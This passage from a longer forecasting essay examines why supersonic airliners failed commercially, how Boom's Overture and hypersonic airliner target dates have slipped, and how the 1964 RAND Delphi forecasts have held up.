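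To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a subsonic jet costs 1 unit per seat-kilometre, with 0.8 for hourly costs and 0.2 for fuel. A jet flying twice as fast and burning k times as much fuel per seat costs 0.4 + 0.2k. With fuel this cheap, a supersonic airliner could burn three times as much per seat and still match the subsonic jet's cost. Concorde's k was around 5 to 7, and at 5 the cost is 1.4 units.

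If the price of fuel then quadruples, as the price of crude oil did in 1973 and 1974, the subsonic jet costs 1.6 and the supersonic one 4.4, or 2.75 times as much. For the supersonic jet to compete at that fuel price, k would have to be 1.5. The calculation also favors Concorde, because it assumes that a seat on it cost no more per hour to buy and maintain than a seat on a 747.

Concorde used so much fuel because its engines had to continuously supply the energy that went into making shock waves. The slender wing that suits Mach 2 also produces little lift at low speed, so the aircraft needed a lot of power to take off and land. Passengers and cargo made up about 6 per cent of its take-off weight, compared with 20 per cent for a 747. If its range had been 2 per cent shorter, it could not have crossed the Atlantic.

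The supersonic airliner also lost most of its possible routes because of sonic booms. In 1964 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested whether people would tolerate them. Military aircraft made 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City in about six months, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026). At the end, 73 per cent of the residents polled thought they could learn to live with booms of that strength. But more than 15,000 people had complained and almost 5,000 had claimed for broken glass and plaster, according to *The Supersonic Transport*, a history of scientists' part in the American debate.

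The FAA was also in charge of building an American supersonic airliner, and many of its market studies continued to assume that the plane would fly at supersonic speed over land. In 1968 the general who ran the project predicted that people would "come to accept the sonic boom". In 1973 the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over the United States.

That left ocean routes, and Concorde didn't have the range to cross the Pacific without stopping. On the North Atlantic it sometimes filled 85 to 90 per cent of its seats, but the early average over all routes was slightly under half. British Airways and Air France eventually made operating profits on it for much of its life, having paid little or nothing towards its development. There was therefore a market for supersonic travel, but only enough to support roughly the existing fleet. Concorde carried more than 2.5 million passengers in total,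 according to *Supersonic Flight's New Golden Age Getting Closer* (Daleo, 2026), which is about as many as United Airlines now carries in five days.

The airlines that turned down Concorde bought big subsonic jets. Joe Sutter, who led the 747's engineering, told FlightGlobal that many people at Boeing and the airlines had expected the 747 to have a limited future because supersonic aircraft would take all the business. Boeing therefore designed it as a good freighter, with the flight deck above the main deck so that cargo could be loaded through the nose. By the late 1990s Boeing had built 1,200 747s, nearly as many as the supersonic airliners IATA had forecast.

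Pan Am and TWA dropped their Concorde options in January 1973, shortly before the American ban took effect and nine months before the oil crisis that is often blamed for Concorde's failure. Both airlines could see the ban coming, and Concorde already looked uneconomic at the old fuel price. Expensive oil then made it very unlikely that any airline would change its mind.

In the spring of 1976, United's president, Richard Ferris, predicted that the airline's fleet in 2026 would include 500-seat supersonic jets for international flights and 1,700-seat double-deckers, according to Gizmodo's *United’s President Predicted in 1976 the Airline Would Fly Supersonic Jets* (2026). United has neither. Ferris was a possible customer with no aircraft to sell, and he correctly predicted that the government would deregulate the airlines. Concorde had started carrying passengers a couple of months earlier,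 and Ferris apparently gave more weight to its entry into service than to airlines' earlier decisions not to buy it.

### The Boeing 2707 and its critics

President Kennedy announced a programme to build an American supersonic airliner on 5 June 1963, the day after Pan Am reserved six Concordes. The inexpensive reservations helped prompt the programme, which cost nearly $1 billion and never produced an aircraft.

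In his proposal to Congress, Kennedy named three dangers, all of which later came about: that engineers might not solve the technical problems, that the aircraft might not be profitable, and that its sonic booms might disturb the public too much.

Boeing won the contract with a wing that swung outwards for landing and back for fast flight. After another year of work on the design, the company admitted that the machinery to move the wing was too heavy. The FAA then chose a much larger aircraft, because more seats would spread the costs. As the design weight grew from 350,000 pounds in Kennedy's proposal to 750,000, the sonic boom's expected pressure on the ground during acceleration rose to 3.5 pounds per square foot. Kennedy's proposal had compared a boom of 2.5 pounds per square foot to a nearby explosion or clap of thunder.

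Sales forecasts for the 2707 rose even as the aircraft got worse. FAA-commissioned studies raised expected sales from an original 25–125 aircraft to 500, and then to more than 800. These forecasts can't be properly tested because the 2707 was never for sale, but Concorde's sales of 14 aircraft suggest that the lowest figure, 25, was the closest. *Advanced High-Speed Aircraft* notes that the FAA officials in charge over the decade all publicly supported the project.

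Others correctly concluded early on that the programme had no direct economic justification, including the RAND Corporation in 1962 and the Stanford Research Institute soon afterwards. Their findings are more credible because the FAA, which had paid for both studies, was hoping for the opposite answer. Kennedy's proposal still used the Stanford market estimates.

In 1969 President Nixon ordered two reviews. Officials on one committee seriously doubted that the aircraft could compete with subsonic jets. They also thought Concorde's viability "very much in doubt" because of its noise, range and cost per seat. A panel led by the physicist Richard Garwin carried out the other review and recommended ending the contracts. Nixon kept both reviews confidential and went ahead with the aircraft.

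William Shurcliff, a physicist at a Harvard accelerator laboratory, started the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967 after reading an article by the Swedish aeronautical expert Bo Lundberg. The League mailed newspapers maps of the areas the booms would reach. Congress ended funding for the American supersonic airliner in 1971.

The 2707 never flew, so the forecast that it would fail in the market was never tested. The forecast that Concorde would fail proved correct, for the reasons Nixon's officials gave. These critics did better than the FAA by comparing the cost of a supersonic seat with that of a subsonic one, which required no knowledge of future inventions. Pessimism alone doesn't explain their success, since the people who doubted the 747 were also pessimistic and were wrong.

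The third aircraft, the Tupolev Tu-144, was built by the Soviet Union. A 1963 plan called for the first one in 1966. It flew on the last day of 1968, two months before Concorde, and its schedule had slipped by a similar proportion to Concorde's. A Tu-144 crashed at the Paris Air Show in 1973. The Soviet government owned both the factory and the airline, Aeroflot, so it could start passenger service roughly when it liked, but it couldn't make the service worth continuing. Aeroflot began carrying passengers on the Tu-144 in November 1977 and stopped seven months later, after 55 passenger flights.

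### Attempts after Concorde

*Advanced High-Speed Aircraft* also forecast large sales, of about 400 improved supersonic airliners between 1990 and 2010. This forecast depended on someone developing a successful model, which nobody did. The study's contributors were more accurate about hypersonic airliners, agreeing that none would enter service before 2010.

NASA tried again in the 1990s with its High-Speed Research programme. Working with Boeing and other companies, it studied an airliner that would carry 300 people at Mach 2.4 for fares at most 20% higher than ordinary ones. Boeing lost interest as the economic problems persisted, and NASA ended the programme in 1999. FlightGlobal reported around then that neither Boeing nor Airbus expected large demand for a supersonic airliner within 20 years. The forecast proved accurate, and it came from two companies that would have had to risk their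 own money to build such an aircraft.

Smaller companies then took up the idea. Aerion Supersonic, based in Nevada, planned a business jet for about ten passengers at Mach 1.4, and Boeing became an investor. Aerion closed in May 2021 because it could not raise the money to start production, although it valued its order book at more than $11 billion. On 3 June Boeing's chief executive, Dave Calhoun, said the company had withdrawn its support because it had decided the business would not be "big enough and meaningful enough", according to AVweb's *Boeing CEO Addresses Decision To Drop Support For Aerion*.

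On the same day, United Airlines announced that it would buy 15 supersonic airliners from Boom Supersonic.

### Boom's dates for Overture

Boom, a Colorado company that Blake Scholl founded in 2014, is developing an airliner called Overture and has given a series of dates for its first flight with paying passengers.

| Date of forecast | First passengers | Slip rate since the previous forecast |
|---|---|---|
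| December 2016 | Early 2020s | |
| June 2017 | 2023 or 2024 | Too vague to calculate |
| June 2019 | 2025 to 2027 | About 1.25 |
| June 2021 | 2029 | About 1.5 |
| February 2025 | End of 2029 | About 0 |
| September 2026 | 2030 | Up to 0.6 |

The 2016 date comes from Dillow (2016), in *Supersonic Travel Is Booming*. In coverage of the 2017 Paris Air Show, Aviation Week's *Boom Supersonic reveals orders growth in Paris* gave 2023 and AIN's *Boom Order Book Up To 76, CEO Says* (2017) gave 2024. Creedy (2019), in *Boom remains upbeat on delayed supersonic airliner*, reported 2025 to 2027. Between June 2017 and September 2026, the date moved by about six and a half years, a slip rate of 0.7. The aircraft also changed from a 45-seat design for Mach 2.2 to a 64- to 80-seat design for Mach 1.7, so part of the delay is due to the redesign.

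Boom's target date stayed the same for nearly four years after 2021, but the schedule for the steps leading up to it changed. Fortune (2021) listed the company's schedule in June 2021. PaxEx.Aero transcribed the new schedule that Scholl gave in February 2025. A month later, Fortune (2025) reported the expected year of the first flight.

| Step | Date given in 2021 | Date given in early 2025 | Delay |
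|---|---|---|---|
| Start of production | 2023 | Mid-2026 | About 3 years |
| First aircraft leaves the factory | 2025 | Early 2028 | About 3 years |
| First flight | 2026 | 2028 | 2 years |
| First passengers | 2029 | End of 2029 | Less than 1 year |

Boom kept its target date despite the delay by cutting the time planned for flight tests and certification from about three years to between one and two. Concorde needed almost seven years for this stage. Boeing needed 22 months for the 787, a subsonic airliner, even though it had been certifying jets for half a century. Boom has never certified an aircraft, and it is also designing its own engine because Rolls-Royce, its former partner, decided that supersonic jets were not a priority. Commonwealth Fusion Systems has kept its power-plant date in much the same way.

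Boom's one finished aircraft is the XB-1, a small test jet. In November 2016 the company expected to fly it in late 2017 (press release in Wings, 2016). It first flew in March 2024 and went supersonic in January 2025 (Boom Supersonic, *Fact Sheet*). The first flight took more than seven years instead of about one, an overrun ratio of around 7. Short forecasts easily produce high ratios, so this one does not justify multiplying Overture's schedule by 7. Still, the XB-1 used existing engines and did not have to meet the rules for carrying the public. PaxEx.Aero reported that Scholl nevertheless expected to develop Overture in half the time.

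More recently, in February 2025, Scholl hoped to have the engine producing thrust by about the end of that year. *Boom Supersonic Fires Prototype Engine Core for First Time* (Ryan, 2026) reported that engineers first fired the core, which consists of the compressor, combustor and high-pressure turbine, on 21 November 2026. Even if the core counts as the engine, this took 21 months instead of the hoped-for 11, a ratio of about 2. Before certification, Boom still has to build and test a complete engine, which also needs a fan and a second turbine to drive it.

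The test was an achievement for a company that had never built an engine. The same core will go into a 42-megawatt gas turbine for data centres. Boom plans to start delivering the turbine in mid-2027, years before any airliner. Turbine sales could pay for part of Overture, and running the turbines could reveal faults in the core early. The sales could also turn Boom into a turbine company that no longer needs an airliner. According to Forecast International, investors had put more than $600 million into the airliner and engine by August 2025. Concorde cost $3.25 billion to develop, not adjusted for inflation.

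Scott Kirby, United's chief executive, has become less hopeful about Boom's Overture than he was in 2021. In early 2026 he put the chance of Boom "flying or not" at 50-50, while the aviation analyst Richard Aboulafia said it would never happen, according to Yahoo Finance's *United Airlines CEO Sets Boom Overture Odds At 50-50*. In an interview released on 28 October, Kirby said of the target date, "It's not going to happen in '29." EconoTimes' *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic's Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target* (2026) notes that he did not say whether he meant certification or passenger service. If he meant passenger service, his view matched Boom's own target, which was already 2030, as National Geographic's *Supersonic Flight Didn't End With Concorde. It's (Quietly) Coming Back* (2026) had reported in September. A year earlier, Forecast International had expected service to slip into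 the 2030s.

### Boom's order book

Scholl said in 2017 that Boom had 76 commitments from five airlines, adding, "These aren't letters of intent." By 2025 the total was 130, from three airlines: 50 for United, 60 for American and 20 for Japan Airlines. It no longer included the ten for Virgin that were counted in 2017.

Most of the 130 Overtures on Boom's order book are options. United's 15 firm purchases depend on the aircraft meeting the airline's safety, operating and sustainability requirements, according to Boom Supersonic's *United Adding Supersonic Speeds with New Agreement to Buy Aircraft* (2021). Concorde's makers turned just over 100 options into 14 deliveries. At that rate Boom would deliver about 18 Overtures, which a factory designed to build 33 a year could produce in roughly six months.

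Forecast International considers the comparison with Concorde unfair, because Boom is aiming for much lower running costs and fares of about $5,000 for a transatlantic return trip. A Concorde return ticket cost $12,000 in 2003. If Boom achieves those fares, the old conversion rate will be far too low. But the fares are also a forecast, and they depend on the fuel consumption of an engine that hasn't yet been fully built.

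### The overland ban and the X-59

The American ban on supersonic flight over land is still in force, but in June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to lift it. On 30 June 2026 the agency proposed replacing the speed limit with a noise limit (Novak, 2026, *FAA Takes First Step to Scrap the Ban on Supersonic Flights*). It hopes to finish the rule by mid-2027 and planned a separate proposal in 2026 on noise at take-off and landing.

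Boom's plan for land routes relies on the temperature of the air. Because sound travels faster in the warmer air near the ground, a shock wave bends upwards as it descends. If the aircraft is moving more slowly than the speed of sound at ground level, the wave turns back before anyone hears it. In still air the limit is the speed of sound at sea level divided by the speed of sound at cruising altitude:

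1,225 / 1,060 ≈ Mach 1.16

Boom says that Overture could reach Mach 1.3 in the right weather without its sonic boom reaching the ground. A strong headwind raises this speed limit, but it slows the aircraft over the ground by about as much. Flying from New York to Los Angeles at the still-air limit would save a little over an hour. The XB-1 has flown supersonically six times without an audible boom on the ground, so the method works, but it gives up most of the extra speed that passengers would be paying for over the ocean.

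NASA is trying to make sonic booms quieter. Its X-59, a research aircraft built by Lockheed Martin, has a very long nose and a shape that keeps the shock waves from merging into one sharp bang. In 2018 NASA planned to fly it in 2021. It first flew in October 2025, an overrun ratio of about 2, and broke the sound barrier in 2026. Witnesses to a flight that June described the sound as a "quiet thump".

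The FAA tested public reaction to ordinary sonic booms in Oklahoma City in 1964, and NASA still has to do the same for the X-59's quieter one. Bernd Liebhardt, who studies supersonic airliners at the German Aerospace Center, told National Geographic that the X-59's shape may not sufficiently reduce the stronger booms that an aircraft makes while accelerating and turning. A supersonic flight between two inland cities would have to accelerate over people's homes.

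## Hypersonic passenger flight and its target dates

A hypersonic airliner would have to fly at Mach 5 or faster, at least two and a half times as fast as Concorde. Since the 1970s, engineers, a US president and several companies have given dates for when one would fly. Going from Concorde's Mach 2 to Mach 5 requires different materials and engines, and it saves passengers less time than one might expect from the increase in speed.

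### Heat

Air that meets the nose of an aircraft comes almost to a stop relative to it, and the energy of its motion turns into heat. That energy grows with the square of the speed, so the heating does too. The temperature at the nose is

T₀ = T(1 + 0.2M²)

where T is the temperature of the outside air in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero) and M is the Mach number. At cruising altitude T is about 217 K, or −56 °C.

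| Speed | Temperature at the nose (K) | In degrees Celsius |
|---|---|---|
| Mach 0.85 | 248 | −25 |
| Mach 2 | 391 | 117 |
| Mach 3 | 608 | 335 |
| Mach 5 | 1,302 | 1,029 |

The formula slightly overstates the last figure, because air takes more energy to heat by one degree as it gets hotter. The temperature at Mach 5 is nearer 1,225 K, still well above the melting point of aluminium. Concorde's aluminium skin could withstand Mach 2. The American Spectator's *Mach Miracles* puts the practical limit for titanium alloys at Mach 5, beyond which designers would need ceramic composites.

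Only the nose and the front edges of the wings get close to these temperatures, because the rest of the skin radiates heat away. But on a long flight the heat has time to soak inwards, towards the fuel and the cabin. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The National Aero-Space Plane* (1989) explains that a vehicle climbing to orbit gets hotter at its peak than a hypersonic cruiser, but the climb takes only about 30 minutes. A cruiser might fly for several hours and would need much more cooling. A brief flight at Mach 5 therefore leaves much of an airliner's heat problem untested.

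### Engines

An ordinary jet engine compresses incoming air with spinning blades, burns fuel in it, and uses the exhaust to drive a turbine that turns the blades. The intake must first slow the air, which at Mach 5 heats it to about 1,300 K. Raising its pressure tenfold in the compressor would then heat it to about 2,500 K, hotter than the turbine could survive, even before the engine burned any fuel. At Mach 2, the same compressor would deliver air at about 750 K, which leaves plenty of room to heat it further by burning fuel.

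A ramjet has no compressor or turbine. The aircraft's own speed compresses the air, so the engine produces no thrust at a standstill. A perfect intake would raise the air's pressure about eightfold at Mach 2 and more than 500-fold at Mach 5, though real ones do worse. A ramjet slows the air to below the speed of sound before burning fuel, and above roughly Mach 6 this makes the air too hot for the fuel to add much thrust. A scramjet, or supersonic combustion ramjet, keeps the air moving faster than sound. The air stays cooler, but the fuel has only about a thousandth of a second to mix and burn.

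A hypersonic airliner would have to take off from a runway, so it would need at least two kinds of engine, or one that changes from one kind to another in flight. Trevithick (2026) calls a practical combination of turbine and ramjet "something of a holy grail" in *High-Speed Aircraft Startup Hermeus Joins Forces With Northrop Grumman*. The American X-30 was meant to fly from a runway into orbit. According to GAO's *National Aerospace Plane* (1992), its engine would have had one mode up to Mach 3, a ramjet mode to Mach 6 and a scramjet mode to Mach 16, with rockets beyond that. Tests suggested that the engine would work well at high speeds but lack thrust at low ones.

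### The time saved

London to Sydney is about 17,000 kilometres. At cruising speed throughout, the trip would take about 19 hours at Mach 0.85, 8 at Mach 2 and 3 at Mach 5. Going from Mach 0.85 to Mach 2 saves 11 hours, while the much larger increase from Mach 2 to Mach 5 saves only 5.

An airliner also has to speed up and slow down. Suppose it does both at a steady 0.5 metres per second every second. That is brisker than Concorde, which took 15 minutes to reach Mach 1, according to The American Spectator, an average of about 0.33. While its speed is changing, the aircraft averages half its cruising speed, so each of these phases wastes half the time it takes. The total loss is

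cruising speed / acceleration

At Mach 5, or about 1,475 metres a second, that comes to 49 minutes. At Mach 2 it is 20 minutes.

| Speed | London–Sydney, cruise only | London–Sydney, with speeding up and slowing | New York–London, with speeding up and slowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mach 0.85 | 18.9 hours | 19.0 hours | 6.3 hours |
| Mach 2 | 8.0 hours | 8.3 hours | 2.9 hours |
| Mach 5 | 3.2 hours | 4.0 hours | 1.9 hours |

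The Mach 5 airliner saves only about an hour over the Mach 2 one between New York and London, because it is speeding up or slowing down for more than three quarters of the distance. Time at the airports would be the same for both.

The American start-up Hermeus announced a Mach 5 airliner in 2019 and promised New York to London in 90 minutes. On the assumptions above, that would take nearly twice the acceleration. Hermeus hoped for a range of 4,600 miles (7,400 kilometres), according to WTOP's *Hermeus hypersonic jet aims to fly New York to London* (2019). With that range, the aircraft would have to refuel twice on the way to Sydney. Allowing 45 minutes for each stop, and three rounds of speeding up and slowing down, the trip would take about seven hours. A Mach 2 airliner that could fly the route non-stop would take just over eight.

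In a technology roadmap for hypersonic airliners written for an MIT class, Gochenaur and Tommila (2023) put the practical speed limit at Mach 10 for the same reason. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that early NASA studies had found Mach 6 and above uncompetitive with Mach 2 to 3, partly because the gain from extra speed shrinks and partly because hydrogen fuel is expensive. An airliner designed for Mach 3.2 could burn kerosene and weigh about 200 tonnes less than one designed for Mach 5.

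### The X-15 and the "Orient Express"

A pilot first flew faster than Mach 5 in June 1961, in the X-15, a rocket plane that a bomber carried aloft and dropped. In October 1967 another pilot flew an X-15 at Mach 6.7, still the record for a piloted aeroplane. Heat burned holes in the lower tail fin on that flight, and that aircraft never flew again. In 199 flights, X-15 pilots spent a total of less than an hour and a half above Mach 5, a tiny fraction of Concorde's flight-test time.

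The X-15 had shown that people could fly at hypersonic speeds, and some engineers expected airliners to follow within a few decades. According to Gochenaur and Tommila, Kirkham and Hunt of NASA thought in 1977 that hypersonic airliners might arrive in the early 2000s. They judged that a 200-passenger aircraft flying at Mach 6 need not be prohibitively heavy if engineers could improve its engines, cooling and structure.

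President Reagan set the most famous target date for hypersonic passenger flight in a February 1986 speech (Los Angeles Times, *President's Text*, 1986). He promised research on a "new Orient Express" that could take off from an airport near Washington "by the end of the next decade", accelerate to as much as 25 times the speed of sound, and either enter orbit or reach Tokyo within two hours. *Time* reported that few experts expected it so soon.

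Reagan's speech had combined two different aircraft. The government was working on the X-30, an experimental vehicle that would carry a crew of two to orbit at Mach 25, whereas an airliner would fly at perhaps Mach 5 to 10. The programme had no plan to develop an airliner, as the Office of Technology Assessment pointed out three years later, so the date in the speech was not a reliable forecast for passenger flight. Building the X-30 would also not have been the cheapest way to get an airliner.

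In 1989 the X-30's managers planned to start test flights in October 1994 and reach orbit by September 1996. An operational successor might follow in about 2005, or before 2000 if almost everything went right. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Shortcuts to the Future* (1987), an Air Force official said that a technology forecast from 1963–64 had turned out "extremely conservative", and expected the same of the new one. The magazine predicted that the X-30 would probably be ready for demonstration before 2000. It also reported an estimate that making a gram of antiprotons a year might take until 2015, but physicists have yet to make a millionth of a gram in total.

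By 1992 the estimated cost of the X-30 programme had risen from $3.1 billion to as much as $17 billion, more than fourfold after inflation. The technology phase was due to end about five years later than scheduled in 1986, a slip rate of roughly 0.8. George Brown, who chaired the House science committee, complained that the first orbital flight seemed "no closer today than we were six years ago", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmaker Acts to Retool Space Plane Project*. That implies a slip rate of about 1.

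The programme's officials partly blamed the budget, as fusion researchers often have. They had a case, since Congress provided $150 million for fiscal year 1993 when the agencies had asked for $255 million. But the shortfall doesn't explain why the aircraft was too heavy. The designers had set a take-off limit of 425,000 pounds, and GAO reported that the X-30, as then designed, would weigh at least 550,000 pounds with enough fuel to reach orbit. As late as 1992, the United States had never tested a scramjet in flight.

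GAO's *National Aero-Space Plane* (1993) reported that the decision on whether to build the X-30 had been put off and that the aircraft's first flight date was uncertain. The government ended the programme soon afterwards without building an X-30.

Scramjets eventually flew. NASA's small, uncrewed X-43A reached Mach 9.6 in 2004, running its engine for about ten seconds. In 2013 the Air Force's X-51A flew at about Mach 5 on scramjet power for about 210 seconds, then fell into the Pacific as planned. At that speed, an aircraft covers about 300 kilometres in 210 seconds, less than a fiftieth of the distance from London to Sydney.

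### European studies, Boeing and Reaction Engines

European engineers mostly set later target dates than Reagan did. In the 1980s the German company MBB proposed Sänger, a two-stage spaceplane whose lower stage could be adapted to carry about 230 passengers at Mach 4.4. Its designers hoped Sänger would enter service in the first decade of the 2000s, but Germany dropped it in the mid-1990s, partly because its expected savings over existing rockets were too small.

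In 2005 the European Union began funding LAPCAT, a study of engines for very fast, long-distance flight. One of its designs was the A2, a hydrogen-burning airliner from the British company Reaction Engines. It would carry 300 people from Brussels to Sydney at Mach 5 in under five hours. Alan Bond, who ran the company, said in 2008 that it could be flying within 25 years, or by 2033. The German Aerospace Center's SpaceLiner is a rocket design for about 50 passengers, with service expected no earlier than the 2040s. In 2011 EADS, now Airbus, presented ZEHST, which would exceed Mach 4 using jets, rockets and ramjets in turn. The company aimed for a demonstrator by 2020 and passenger flights by about 2050.

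In June 2018, Boeing released drawings of a Mach 5 airliner that it thought could be in service in 20 to 30 years, or between 2038 and 2048. The American Spectator also described it as decades away.

Announcing these distant dates carries little risk, and ZEHST's passenger date can't be proved wrong until 2050. But the 2020 target for a demonstrator passed with nothing built, which is already some evidence against the schedule.

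Reaction Engines came closest to solving a central engine problem, the heat of the incoming air. Its engine, SABRE, was designed to cool the air before compressing it, using thousands of very thin tubes. In a 2019 ground test, the cooler took in air at about 1,000 °C, as hot as an engine would meet at Mach 5, and cooled it in less than a twentieth of a second. The World Economic Forum's *New York to London in 90 minutes?* (2019) noted that the company was also working with the European Space Agency. Boeing, Rolls-Royce and BAE Systems had invested in the company, but it ran out of money and collapsed in October 2024. It had shown that one of the hardest parts of the engine worked, but no airliner existed to use the engine and no customer was ready to pay for one.

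### Hermeus and Venus Aerospace

Start-ups have given much earlier dates. In July 2022, Hermeus was aiming for 90-minute flights from Atlanta to London by 2031, according to Axios' *Hypersonic jets could fly Atlantans to London in 90 minutes* (2022). Its airliner, Halcyon, would carry 20 passengers at Mach 5. The company also planned to fly Quarterhorse, an uncrewed test aircraft, in 2023.

The first Quarterhorse flew in May 2025. Even if the deadline was the end of 2023, that was about twice as long after the forecast as planned. A larger version reached Mach 1.21 in May 2026 (Mobility Engineering Technology, *Hermeus Quarterhorse Completes First Uncrewed Supersonic Flight*). At that speed and at airliner altitude, air at the nose would reach only about 7 °C, so the flight provided almost no evidence about hypersonic heating. In November Hermeus was still working on the next version, which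 it hopes will pass Mach 2. It plans to put its combined turbine and ramjet engine in a later version (Trevithick).

Halcyon's 2031 date can't be scored yet, but it looks unachievable. If flight testing took as long as Concorde's, the aircraft would have had to make its first flight by about 2024 to enter service in 2031.

Houston-based Venus Aerospace (2022) was two years old when it unveiled an even more ambitious design, Stargazer, a Mach 9 passenger aircraft for "one-hour global travel". It would use a rotating detonation rocket engine, in which a shock wave circles a ring-shaped chamber and burns the fuel at higher pressure than in an ordinary rocket. The European's *6,900mph Business Jet Accelerates Into Reality* gives New York to Tokyo as a one-hour route. Covering that distance takes 59 minutes at a constant 6,900 miles an hour, so the whole flight would take more than an hour with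 the time needed to take off, speed up, slow down and land.

When Venus unveiled Stargazer, it expected to test a scaled drone at subsonic and supersonic speeds over the next year, according to The Debrief's *Mach Nine Stargazer Spaceplane Is Finally Revealed*. The drone flew in February 2024. ASME's *Revolutionizing Hypersonic Travel* calls this a supersonic test, but The European reports that the drone reached Mach 0.9 and that the company deliberately kept it below Mach 1. South China Morning Post's *Tokyo to New York in 1 hour?* says that Stargazer isn't expected before the 2030s, a forecast with no latest date.

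SpaceX would avoid the engine and cruising problems by sending passengers through space. In 2017 it proposed flying them from New York to Shanghai in 39 minutes on its Starship rocket, and in 2018 its president, Gwynne Shotwell, expected this within a decade. Starship has since flown through space and survived re-entry, but the passenger service remains speculative, according to Space Daily's *In 2017, SpaceX proposed flying passengers from New York to Shanghai* (2026).

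The table scores the main dates as of the end of 2026.

| Forecast | Milestone | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirkham and Hunt, 1977 | Hypersonic airliner | Early 2000s | More than 20 years late |
| Reagan, 1986 | Washington to Tokyo in two hours | End of 1999 | At least 27 years late |
| X-30 programme, 1989 | X-30 reaches orbit | 1996 | Never built |
| MBB, 1980s | Sänger in service | 2000s | Never built |
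| Reaction Engines, 2008 | A2 in service | 2033 | Cannot yet be scored; company collapsed |
| EADS, 2011 | ZEHST demonstrator | 2020 | At least 6 years late |
| EADS, 2011 | ZEHST carries passengers | About 2050 | Cannot yet be scored |
| Boeing, 2018 | Mach 5 airliner in service | 2038 to 2048 | Cannot yet be scored |
| SpaceX, 2018 | Passengers travel by rocket | 2028 | Cannot yet be scored |
| Hermeus, 2022 | Quarterhorse flies | 2023 | Flew in 2025 |
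| Hermeus, 2022 | Halcyon carries passengers | 2031 | Cannot yet be scored |

### When the customer is the military

Hermeus has largely stopped presenting itself as an airliner company. In March 2026 it described itself as "a venture-backed defense aviation company". Its stated end goal was sustained ramjet flight this decade, with no mention of passengers, according to ASDNews' *Hermeus Flies Newest Supersonic Plane* (2026). Its Quarterhorse aircraft has since dropped an inert weapon in a test over New Mexico, according to Aviation Week's *Hermeus Demonstrates Store Separation From Quarterhorse*. In November the company agreed to work with the arms maker Northrop Grumman on uncrewed military aircraft.

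Hermeus also sells flight tests. Axios' *Hermeus unveils Ramjet-X, a "high-Mach" aircraft* (2026) describes a 22-foot drone that Quarterhorse would release at about Mach 3. The drone would then accelerate to around Mach 4 and cruise for tens of minutes. Zach Shore, the chief executive, expected a first flight within a year and said, "I can monetize this as a test asset". The flights would give Hermeus useful data on ramjets and on managing heat over longer periods. But Mach 4 isn't hypersonic, and Quarterhorse has yet to fly fast enough to launch the drone as planned.

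Stratolaunch already sells testing at higher speeds. Its uncrewed, air-launched Talon-A can reach Mach 5 and has made more than ten flights (Wall, 2026, *Double digits! Air-launched 'Talon A' hypersonic vehicle notches big flight milestone*). Venus has also broadened its market, raising $91 million in 2026 to bring its engine into production for several uses (Dinner, 2026, *Revolutionary rocket engine company Venus Aerospace raises $91 million to scale design*).

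Military funding could eventually help passenger flight. Air forces paid for much of the early development of jet engines, and airlines benefited. A company with a paying customer is also less likely to fail as Reaction Engines did. But a military drone doesn't need a cabin, a quiet take-off or certification to carry the public, and its buyer may accept a short working life and a very high price. Hermeus could therefore fly faster every year without getting much closer to carrying passengers.

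The change also makes old passenger dates harder to interpret. A company that loses interest in an airliner has no reason to announce a new date for it. If Halcyon lost interest, its date would stay at 2031 and its slip rate would appear to be 0. A slip rate is informative only while the company is still trying to meet the date, so a forecaster should check what the company is spending its money on.

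### Hypersonic flight and fusion

A pilot first exceeded Mach 5 in 1961, showing that crewed hypersonic flight was possible, but 65 years later there is still no hypersonic airliner. Fusion researchers passed the comparable milestone, scientific breakeven, in 2022, and only with lasers. Knowing that a technology is physically possible may therefore help very little in predicting when it will be sold.

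The comparison with fusion has limits. No government has paid for a hypersonic airliner on the scale of ITER or even Concorde, so the long wait is partly due to a lack of effort. Fusion also has a more certain market, because people already buy electricity in enormous quantities. Most airlines declined to buy Concorde despite its speed, and a hypersonic airliner would face the same sonic boom restrictions over land.

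A hypersonic airliner still faces problems of endurance, cost, certification and demand. Its engines and structure would have to survive hours of heating several times a week for years. Regulators would need rules for carrying the public at such speeds, and the South China Morning Post describes those rules as "basically non-existent". The development budget is also easy to underestimate. Gochenaur and Tommila assume that a manufacturer would spend between $200 million and $500 million a year for five years, or at most $2.5 billion, with certification around 2030. In 1992, contractors expected that building and testing two X-30s, which would not have carried paying passengers, would cost more than $13 billion.

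## How expert panels and long-range forecasts have done overall

Most of the forecasters discussed so far were working on the technology, funding it or hoping to sell it. Expert panels should be less biased, and they usually predict dates for dozens of technologies at once. Their record can therefore help show whether fusion and hypersonic passenger flight are unusually hard to predict, or whether most long-range forecasts are this inaccurate.

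### The RAND study of 1964

Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964) described the first published Delphi survey, which they ran at the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute. They approached about 150 people, and 82 took part, just over half of them RAND staff or consultants. The six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war and future weapons. Each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart, and on average 14 or 15 people per panel returned each one.

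In the first round, members of the science panel suggested inventions that the world needed and that seemed feasible within 50 years. Gordon and Helmer cut the suggestions to 49 items. In the second round, each member spread 100 percentage points over a series of time periods for each item, according to when it was likely to come into use. The points were added up from the earliest period, and the year the total reached 50 was the year by which that member thought the item as likely as not to be in use.

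Gordon and Helmer then put the panel's answers in order by year. The median is the middle answer, a quarter of the answers fall before the lower quartile, and a quarter after the upper quartile. In the third round, they told the panel where it agreed and asked dissenters for their reasons. In the fourth, they shared those reasons with the panel and asked for dates again.

Answers could change a lot during the process. The median predicted date for widespread use of drugs that change personality went from 2050 to 2000 to 1983 within a few months. Gordon and Helmer had also reworded the question, and they couldn't tell how much of the shift this caused.

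The table gives the final dates for controlled thermonuclear power, "commercial global ballistic transport" and several other items. The transport item covered both rockets and "boost-glide" vehicles, which launch on a rocket and then glide at hypersonic speed.

| Item | Median | Quartiles | Result at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global satellite communications | 1968 | 1967 to 1970 | Met in 1969 |
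| Simple, cheap contraception, such as a pill | 1970 | 1970 to 1983 | Met; the pill was already on sale |
| Controlled thermonuclear power | 1986 | 1980 to 2000 | At least 40 years late |
| Control of regional weather | 1990 | 1987 to 2000 | At least 36 years late |
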